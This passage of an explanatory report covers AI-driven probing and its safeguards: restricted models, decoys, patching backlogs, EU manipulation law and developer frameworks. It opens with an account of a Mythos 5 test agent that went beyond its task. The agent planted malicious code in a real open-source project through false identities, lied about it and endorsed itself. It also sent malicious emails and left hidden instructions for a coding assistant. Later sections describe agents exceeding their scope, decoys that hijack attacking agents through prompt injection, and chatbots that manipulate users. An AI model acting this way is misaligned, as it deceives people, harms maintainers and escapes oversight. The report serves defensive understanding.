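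In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a computer in the test. It researched the people who maintained the project, created a false identity and submitted the code as an improvement.

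Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. The agent then removed the malicious part, said it had been left in by accident and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the rest. It also joined the discussion under a second false identity and claimed to have checked the code. The Record reports that the agent timed such endorsements to look like independent opinions.

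The agent used closed-loop probing of people to try to get into a computer system. If someone objected to its code, it could try to change that person's mind as well as the code. This partly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that he began to doubt his own conclusion after reading the replies. He didn't realise that an AI had written them. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and evaluating it with Claude's help, and the maintainer rejected the submission. The agent also sent malicious emails to two developers and left hidden instructions for one developer's AI coding assistant.

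AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. The behaviour started on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The facts come mainly from AISI's investigation of its own mistake, though Demir's account supports the central part. AISI plans to have METR review the incident.

The test conditions made misbehaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and hadn't told the agents not to deceive people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But the faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents with the right instructions misbehaved too. According to the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), it is uncertain whether the agent recognised that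 it was dealing with real people. Its reasoning suggested at some times that it did and at others that it didn't.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) included an unauthorised action. This rate isn't a good estimate of how often the model would take such actions elsewhere, because ordinary users don't get the model with its filters off and the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

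### What case reports can't show

Nobody knows how often AI is used to probe systems without permission. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the total number of such accounts depends on the share it catches. For example, the total would be 1,040 if it catches 80% of them and 10,400 if it catches 8%. A rise in bans could also mean that Anthropic got better at catching people. The cases in its September report don't show how common such probing is either, because the company says they are the most notable it has found, not typical ones.

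Government figures have similar problems. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI agents, but CISA gives no number. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reports a marked rise since September 2026. The Swiss agency says the number of freely available AI attack tools nearly doubled in about a month, but that is a count of tools, not attacks. These agencies don't sell AI models, so it is hard to dismiss the whole trend as marketing.

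Some probing will leave no record that anyone recognises. An AI company can watch only its own models, and it can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers. Victims may not notice the probing. The Hacker News reports that Italy's incident response team warned that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic, so defenders have to look for a pattern across them. Some of the Swiss victims came forward voluntarily, so others may have kept quiet.

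It is also hard to tell whether AI changed the outcome. CISA says that AI agents use the same techniques and vulnerabilities that attackers used before, only faster and against more organisations. Speed may be decisive in some cases, but a case report has no comparison group. Without Claude, the Monterrey intruders might never have noticed the industrial server, or they might have found it a week later. Researchers could measure the effect by giving equally skilled testers the same simulated network, letting half of them use AI, and comparing how far each group gets. They would also have to include beginners, since AI may help beginners more than experts.

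## Which safeguards protect software and infrastructure from AI probing?

The intruders at the Monterrey water utility had access to a capable AI model and the business network, but they got no further because none of the passwords Claude tried on the industrial server worked. A safeguard can stop an attack by breaking any one step of the probing loop. AI companies can keep their strongest models from attackers, who then have to use weaker models to choose stimuli. A system's owner can limit how many stimuli the system accepts and how much its responses reveal, and can also remove vulnerabilities so that even a very good prober has less to find.

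### Restricted models and vetted users

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It started in April 2026 with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). Anthropic restricted access because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, according to its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

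OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Blue is for defensive work, and Red is for authorised attacks, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers in November. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework.

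Anthropic and OpenAI check who is asking because they often can't tell from a request such as "Find a vulnerability in this program" whether it came from the program's owner or a thief. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to defenders, but if it accepts some, attackers can lie to it, as GTG-1002's operators did to Claude. Anthropic therefore lets verified security professionals use its models without certain safeguards. OpenAI requires extra identity and account security for GPT-6 Cyber, accepts requests only from approved networks by default, and checks whether the model's actions match what the customer has permission to do. The main weakness is that someone who takes over a vetted customer's computer may pass several of these checks.

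Companies also monitor use for signs of an attack. Anthropic caught GTG-1002, but only after several intrusions had succeeded. False alarms make monitoring slow. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 95% of malicious sessions and 1% of innocent ones. In a million sessions, it flags 95 malicious sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Blocking every flagged session would almost always cut off a legitimate user.

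An agent can also exceed its task when its user means no harm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident. In OpenAI's own tests, without the usual safety instructions, the model exceeded its permitted scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At that lower rate, a group of 1,200 agents would still include about one such run on average, and other agents may copy it, as hundreds did in July with what a couple of them had discovered.

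### The objection from open-weight models

None of these limits apply to an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove its refusals and run it where no company can monitor its use. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who do this, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

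OpenAI has responded by widening access. According to its *Daybreak* page, it is offering defenders $1 billion in credits through a programme meant to help government agencies and essential services that couldn't otherwise afford the models. The credits help with cost but not when the model refuses a Blue customer's request.

Anthropic agrees that other companies will soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, but argues that restricting access gives defenders of the most important software a head start. For everyone else, it offers a scanning tool built on its generally available models. Customers used that tool with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

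The value of the head start depends partly on how far ahead the restricted models are. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic says many available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The gap looks much wider for writing exploits, judging by Anthropic's Firefox test. Restricting access probably kept some ability from attackers for a while, but nobody has measured how much or for how long. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they use it to repair their software.

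### Rate limits and uniform error messages

A prober that can't send many stimuli has to learn more from each response. If the server in the earlier four-byte example allows ten tries a minute but its replies reveal which bytes are right, the 1,024 guesses take less than two hours, so the limit gives little protection. If every wrong code gets the same reply, the 4.3 billion guesses take more than 800 years at the same rate.

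The attacker can spread the guesses over 1,000 internet addresses, which cuts the 800 years to about ten months. The server can count tries per account instead of per address, but then anyone can lock out the real owner by deliberately guessing wrong. Neither safeguard affects someone who has a copy of the software, tests it at full speed on their own computer and sends the real server only the finished exploit.

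Uniform error messages are hard to get right. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a recorded web session without the key by sending the server about a million altered messages and noting which ones produced a different error. The fix was supposed to be making all the errors look alike. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that the flaw still affected 27 of the 100 most visited web domains. Some servers sent matching error messages but still revealed the difference through a delay or a dropped connection.

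### Decoys for human attackers and AI agents

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake computer, file or password that no legitimate user needs. Anyone who touches it is probably an intruder, so its alarms are much more reliable than those from monitoring ordinary traffic. If half the machines on a large network are decoys that look real, an intruder who examines five at random has about a 3% chance of avoiding them all.

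Mohan, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Computational Intelligence Techniques for Defensive Deception*, describe an experiment on a network of two client computers and a database server. An attacker tried to steal the database 100 times under each of four conditions:

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 100 | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 250 seconds |
| Fixed decoys | 42 | 262 seconds |
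| Decoys that adapt and delay the attacker | 40 | 630 seconds |
| Decoys that adapt and deny the attacker access | 11 | 257 seconds |

Fixed decoys provided most of the protection, and denying access stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past them. But each successful attack took only minutes on a tiny network, so the results are weak evidence of how well these safeguards would work against an intruder who has weeks to learn which machines are real.

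Decoys can exploit the fact that language models, unlike people, sometimes follow instructions hidden in the material they read. In 2024 Dario Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, a system whose decoy services returned such instructions to an attacking agent, which then wasted its effort or exposed its own computer. They reported success in more than 95% of their trials. The agents used models from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to hijack.

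Other traps rely on habits of thought. GrammaTech's *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human and AI Based Penetration Testers* compares human testers with a language-model agent on the same simulated attacks. The agent was more prone to base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. A defender might use this by planting promising clues in places where they are nearly always worthless.

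Two traps designed for people failed against the agent. One recorded when a visitor opened a collapsed section of a web page, to show what interested them. The agent read the page's entire source code as soon as it loaded, so the record could not show what interested it. The other trap displayed a sharply worded warning after a particular action, to interrupt the attacker's thinking. The agent had already read that warning in the source code, before any action triggered it.

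These failures make sense because both traps depend on how a person looks at a screen. The finding on base-rate neglect needs more support because GrammaTech published it on a company blog without sample sizes, and another model might not have the same bias.

### Responses that hide a system's limits

A real system can also mislead a prober through its own behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants, or what limits them, from how they act. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) work out how a system can spoil that inference while giving up as little performance as possible.

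Their example is a radar tracking a hostile target, such as an aircraft. The aircraft sends out interference, watches how the radar changes its signal, and tries to infer the radar's power budget. On probe k, the radar picks the signal βₖ that makes uₖ(β), the clarity of its view under that interference, as large as possible without breaking this limit:

g(β) ≤ γₖ

Here g(β) is the amount of resources a signal β uses, and γₖ is the most the radar can use. The aircraft's operators know uₖ because the aircraft caused the interference, and they can observe βₖ. They want to find g.

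It can reason like an economist who studies a shopper's purchases. If signal βₛ would have given the radar a clearer view on probe t than the signal it chose, then βₛ must have been too expensive at the time. The responses are consistent with some budget if there are positive numbers ĝ and λ such that, for every pair of probes s and t:

ĝₛ − ĝₜ − λₜ[uₜ(βₛ) − uₜ(βₜ)] ≥ 0

Here ĝₛ is the estimated cost of signal βₛ, and λₜ converts a gain in clarity into a cost. If the true budget passes this test by a wide margin, the aircraft can reliably identify it. The margin is the smallest amount by which the budget passes on any pair.

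The radar hides its budget by acting as if its limits were slightly different numbers, γ̃ₖ. It picks them like this:

minimise Σₖ (γ̃ₖ − γₖ)², so that the new margin ≤ (1 − η) × the old margin

The number η sets how much the radar hides. At 0 the radar behaves normally, at 0.5 it must halve the margin by which its signals fit its true limit, and at 1 no margin remains. For example, a radar with a limit of 10 units might act as if its limit were 9.8 on one probe and 10.3 on the next. Each signal is nearly as good as the best one, but together they fit the true limit poorly. The method assumes that the radar can exceed its limit slightly.

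In a simulation with 100 probes, small departures from the real limits reduced the margin a lot, and hiding more required larger departures. Pattanayak and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, if the radar measures the interference imperfectly, the chance that the hiding fails is at most φᴷ, where K is the number of probes and φ is a number below 1. If φ were 0.95, the chance of failure after 100 probes would be at most 0.6%.

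The aircraft in this model doesn't suspect the trick. One that did might correct for it, a case Pattanayak and colleagues leave to future research. Most software also couldn't use the method. A bank's server can't return a slightly wrong balance, and a program that crashes on a malformed file reveals the fault however it behaves otherwise. The method suits systems with many almost equally good ways to respond, such as a network that can send traffic by several routes.

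### Finding the flaws first

A software company can test its own code before release, using the source code and as many copies of the program as it likes. Google uses several AI models to search Chrome for security bugs. According to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026), Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined. One flaw the search found had been in the code for more than 13 years. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

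Testing cannot prove that a program has no flaws left. Suppose a program has 50 flaws and the owner finds and fixes 80% of them. Ten remain, and an attacker whose search is equally good but works differently will find about eight. The owner does better if the attacker uses a similar model in a similar way, because that search will mostly turn up flaws the owner has already fixed.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent memory errors by checking every access to memory, either before the program runs or while it runs. A program therefore can't write past the end of a block unnoticed. Google has reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its engineers wrote more of their new code in such languages. Chrome's developers are also writing new components in Rust.

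Rewriting old code in a memory-safe language such as Rust is expensive, and Rust lets programmers switch off some checks where they need direct control of memory. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent logic bugs. Anthropic's public list of flaws found by Claude includes a critical one in Rocket.Chat, which is written mainly in TypeScript, a memory-safe language. The flaw let attackers bypass the login and act as administrators.

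### Disclosure and the race to patch

Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software usually reports it privately. Under the usual rules of coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The delay gives users time to install the fix.

But attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes AI agents doing this on the server mentioned earlier. Speed therefore matters most once a fix is public. Google is trying out two Chrome security releases a week instead of one, which would cut the average wait for the next release from about three and a half days to less than two. It is also developing a way to update parts of the browser without a full restart, since many people put off restarting.

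AI can both find flaws and write patches for them. Popa and Flynn (2025) introduced CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that writes patches, because people alone would struggle to keep up with the flaws AI finds. Tests of AI-written patches have been discouraging so far. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) describes a study by the security company 1Password, in which 49.3% of the patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Only 26% fixed it cleanly, and another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved. The models did much better with more background about the software, so an owner who knows the code may get better patches than a stranger.

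False reports also use up the time of people who could be fixing real flaws. On 1 October Google stopped accepting most reports to its reward programme for open-source flaws until the end of the year. It said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority weren't valid.

### Does repair keep pace with discovery?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, but that share will probably rise because they had had little time to use those disclosed in the summer.

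Attackers exploited about 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month, so most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. Google says attackers may be using AI to turn patches and disclosures into exploits more quickly. A defensive AI agent found one flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure.

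Google's figures count discoveries and attacks, but not repairs. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard does count repairs, though only for open-source flaws found by Claude. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
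| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if no new reports arrived. Claude had also produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by then, most of which no person had reviewed.

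The backlog includes some reports that need no repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, partly because some maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic's own accuracy figure is much higher, at 94.2%, but it covers only findings that outside security firms checked. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

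Outsiders dispute the number of repairs too. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in September. By November its count was only 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger and the dashboard show nearly the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic, so the dispute is over which ones count as fixed. By either count, far fewer flaws had been fixed than reported.

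On the public evidence, large software companies are keeping up best with repairs, while open-source projects, whose code those companies often use, are falling well behind. TechRadar reports that Microsoft's monthly fixes rose from 79 in March to 966 in September. A company can assign paid engineers to the work, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of fixes doesn't show how many known flaws remain unfixed, however, or how many customers have installed the updates.

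### Separate plant networks and manual control

The owner of an industrial plant may have to wait years to replace a vulnerable controller, but can stop stimuli from reaching it in the meantime. A firewall between the office and plant networks blocks most messages. A data diode, a device that physically restricts data to one direction, lets readings leave the plant and blocks all messages coming in through it.

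Plants often make exceptions to network isolation for remote maintenance, and each one is a possible way in. A data diode, which lets data leave the plant's network but blocks incoming traffic, also doesn't protect the readings it sends out. The water-plant researchers trained their surrogate models on this kind of data, so an intruder who stole it could build a similar model and practise on that without touching the plant.

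Manual control limits the damage from probing but doesn't stop the probing itself. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and people knew how to use them. In May 2025, US agencies including CISA advised infrastructure owners to take control systems off the public internet, separate them from office networks and practise running them by hand.

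AI that a plant's owner installs can weaken this separation, since it needs data from the plant and may send commands back. On 3 December 2025, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published joint guidance on such AI with agencies from several other countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany. It advises owners to understand the risks of AI, check that they have a good reason to use it, decide who is responsible for it, and make sure people can oversee and override it. It also recommends sending data out of the plant instead of giving outside AI systems lasting access to it, and says that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI used by the plant much more fully than AI used to attack it.

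### Duties under EU law

Two EU laws make some of these safeguards mandatory. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

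From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, fix new ones without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years. These later duties don't cover products already on the market unless the manufacturer changes them substantially, so they won't apply to many old industrial controllers. Volunteers who write free software outside any business are also largely exempt, which spares them fines but doesn't help them deal with AI-generated reports.

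NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, applies to organisations that provide important services, including energy, water, transport and healthcare. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline. Organisations must manage risks from their suppliers, deal with vulnerabilities, keep backups and plan how to keep operating during a crisis. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, give more detail within 72 hours and normally send a final report within a month after that.

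A 24-hour warning may still come too late for the first victim. At Hugging Face, the agents went from the first data leak to running their own code on the company's servers in less than a day. The warning is more useful to other organisations with the same flaw, if they can install a fix or disconnect the affected system before the attackers reach them.

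## Which safeguards protect people from being probed and manipulated?

A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to every customer, but nobody can do that with human tendencies, such as keeping whichever option is already selected or wanting something more when it seems to be running out. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes such tendencies as mental shortcuts. They lead to predictable mistakes, but they also save people from having to read every search result before clicking on one, so few people would want to lose them even if they could.

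Most safeguards apply to whoever does the probing or to the data they need. Lawmakers can ban certain kinds of influence, ethics committees can refuse an experiment, and developers can change what a model learns from its users. Teaching people to resist manipulation also helps, but so far only a little.

### The EU's two manipulation bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The ban on manipulative techniques, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of these are true:

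1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

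Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a weakness due to someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to decide. The Act treats people in these groups as already less able to protect themselves.

According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a system can break the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques without any human intending the manipulation. For instance, it may have learned to manipulate people by gaming their feedback, as the chatbot trained on simulated users did. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions. The guidelines aren't binding, so courts may read the Act differently.

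A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but left these bans unchanged, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### A chatbot that tests lonely users

Suppose a companion chatbot offers a paid version for €10 a month. Its software tries different appeals on users who seem lonely, records who pays, and repeats whatever works best. Real apps already do something similar to keep people talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt.

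Whether an appeal is prohibited depends first on the technique. Telling users that the paid version includes voice calls is ordinary advertising. A chatbot that says it will suffer if the user doesn't subscribe makes a false claim and exploits the user's attachment, so it probably meets the second condition of Article 5(1)(a). It makes no difference if a bandit algorithm found the appeal and nobody at the company read it.

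Article 5(1)(b) fits less well, because the Commission says loneliness can affect anyone and isn't a specific social or economic situation. But if most of the users who respond are teenagers, people with mental disabilities or people deep in debt, the company may be breaking that ban too.

The company's own tests could help a regulator prove distortion. Suppose 2% of users subscribe after a plain offer and 5% after the emotional appeal. If the company assigned users at random and tested enough of them, about three in every five people who subscribed after the appeal would not have done so after the plain offer. The regulator would still have to show that the appeal impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, since a clearer description of the product could also raise sales. Regulators normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but the Commission lets them look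 at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In its examples, a companion app that makes users so dependent that they may become suicidal can break the ban. A companion app that is designed to seem human and keeps users more engaged is legal under Article 5 if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

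If the chatbot's emotional appeal persuades 3,000 extra people to pay €120 a year, the company earns €360,000. But the Commission also says the effect on each individual must be significant, and losing €120 usually isn't. The bans would therefore probably apply to this chatbot only if some users spent more than they could afford or became seriously dependent on it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise describes the threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective.

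### Data protection, platform and consumer law

Other EU laws cover some of what Article 5 misses. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company needs a legal basis for using people's conversations in its tests, and it must process the data fairly and collect no more than it needs. If the chatbot infers that someone is depressed, that inference is health data, and using it usually requires explicit consent. Users can also refuse profiling for direct marketing. These rules interrupt the probing loop at step 4, because the company can't update its model of people without records of their responses.

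Consent is weak protection, though, if the company designs the consent screen. Deceptive Design describes a study by Chile's consumer agency in which more than 70,000 people saw different cookie notices. Switching tracking off by default raised the share who rejected it by 86 percentage points. European data protection authorities treat manipulative consent screens as unfair, but a company can A/B test a notice's wording and layout until more people click "accept".

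The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from using dark patterns, which are designs that deceive or manipulate users. It also bans them from showing children ads based on profiling and from using sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target ads at anyone. The largest platforms must assess the risks of their recommender systems and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. A companion app that only provides private conversations generally isn't an online platform, so most of these rules wouldn't apply to it.

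The 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices fits better. A regulator only has to show that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, not that it causes significant harm. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing this directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal would restrict personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which describes the lonely-user test fairly well. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, question whether it would protect people adequately from AI agents and personalised prices.

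The proposal would also let people turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes members of the European Parliament who object that an off switch hidden in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user. The cookie study supports their objection, since it suggests that far more people would avoid these features if they were off by default. The Parliament and the member states could still change this provision before the proposal becomes law.

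### Enforcement so far

There is little sign that anyone has enforced the manipulation bans. AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reported no formal enforcement action over prohibited practices in the first half of 2026. Responsibility for enforcement is also divided. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose maker also built the underlying model and AI built into the largest platforms, while national authorities oversee the rest. A small companion app running on another company's model would fall to a national authority.

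Regulators have made more use of the other laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million for processing data without a valid legal basis and failing to check users' ages, not for manipulation. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because its blue check marks misled people about which accounts it had verified. In July 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the DSA, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

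### Rules outside the EU

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any unfair or deceptive business practice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial. As far as the size of the harm is concerned, the chatbot that takes €120 from each of 3,000 people would therefore be easier to challenge under this policy than under Article 5. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

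Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might mistake them for a human, and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. Texas bans AI systems intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime, but the need to prove intent would make the law hard to use against a company whose chatbot learned this behaviour by itself.

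Since April 2025, Britain's competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for unfair commercial practices without going to court first. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and let people switch off personalised recommendations.

### Consent for behavioural experiments

University researchers normally need informed consent from the people they experiment on, which means that participants know what will happen and can refuse. An independent ethics committee also reviews the plan. It can let researchers mislead participants or skip consent, but usually only if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impractical.

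Commercial A/B tests often fall outside both requirements. The US rules on human research mainly bind work that the federal government funds or conducts, and they define research as an investigation meant to produce general knowledge. A company's test of two payment screens to increase its sales fits neither description. In Europe the GDPR still applies to any personal data involved, but a company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent. Deceptive Design warns that once a test shows a design to be more profitable, a business is likely to adopt it with little discussion of whether users understand what they are agreeing to.

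Requiring consent for every test would be excessive. In 16 studies with 5,873 people, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that many participants objected to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they did not object to giving either policy to everyone. The objection is mistaken when both options are harmless, because without a test the company or hospital still picks one but never learns whether it was the better choice. The lonely-user test is different, because some of its appeals would be wrong to use on anyone.

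Ethics committees are also poorly suited to reviewing a bandit algorithm or a chatbot, which may produce millions of different messages after the committee has approved the plan. They could instead review the system's goal and refuse a system that is rewarded when lonely people pay, or require it to stop when someone's spending rises sharply. Review doesn't always protect people, though, since the Zurich researchers had gone through it before their secret experiment on Reddit.

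### How AI developers treat manipulation

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. They disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the list:

| Framework | Treatment of manipulation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Added a capability threshold in September 2025 | Misuse could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations |
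| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tracked persuasion from 2023, dropped it in April 2025 | Keeps the framework for severe new risks whose harm is sudden or can't be undone |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold in the October 2024 version | Persuasion not yet understood well enough |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | One of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess | Could distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers |

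Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold, which is for harm on a severe scale. A model can stay below that threshold and still influence people, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the company's own experiments.

OpenAI deals with persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard pre-release tests. Anthropic's rules of conduct tell Claude not to manipulate people and to treat any influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

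The debate experiments partly support OpenAI's decision. Most of the AI's effect on opinions wore off within months, so a single conversation rarely does permanent damage to someone's beliefs. But people can act before the effect fades, for example by voting or sending money to a fraudster, and they can't undo that by changing their mind later.

The disagreement matters less in Europe because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the voluntary EU code, which commits them to assess manipulation whether or not their own frameworks include it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties underlying the code, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's first formal requests for information concerned security, outside testing, monitoring and copyright.

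All these thresholds concern large-scale or high-stakes manipulation by very capable models. The lonely-user chatbot doesn't need great skill or a large audience, so its maker could run it on an ordinary model that falls below all of them.

### Safer training and better audits

A developer can reduce the danger by not training on feedback that can be gamed. It might ignore ratings from conversations about health, money or relationships, where people are most likely to reward something that hurts them. It could also ask users weeks later whether the advice helped, or use thumbs-down ratings only to flag possible faults for a person to examine. But ignoring sensitive conversations discards useful complaints, and few people answer a survey weeks later. Filtering out only the obviously harmful examples didn't reliably work in the 2024 simulation.

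Another method protects people by using a surrogate for them. In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed that a recommender system should first predict how its choices would change users' preferences, then be penalized for changes outside a range considered safe. This worked on simulated users, but on a real platform somebody would have to decide which changes in a person's preferences are safe, which is partly a moral question.

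Auditors should also report results separately for different types of user. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies in 1% of conversations with most people but in 40% of conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users. The overall rate is 1.8%, which looks almost normal. Separate figures would make the problem obvious, but only if the auditor had treated those users as a group. Checking 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level would produce about five false alarms by chance, so any alarming result needs a second test on new conversations. The auditor may also need sensitive data to form the groups.

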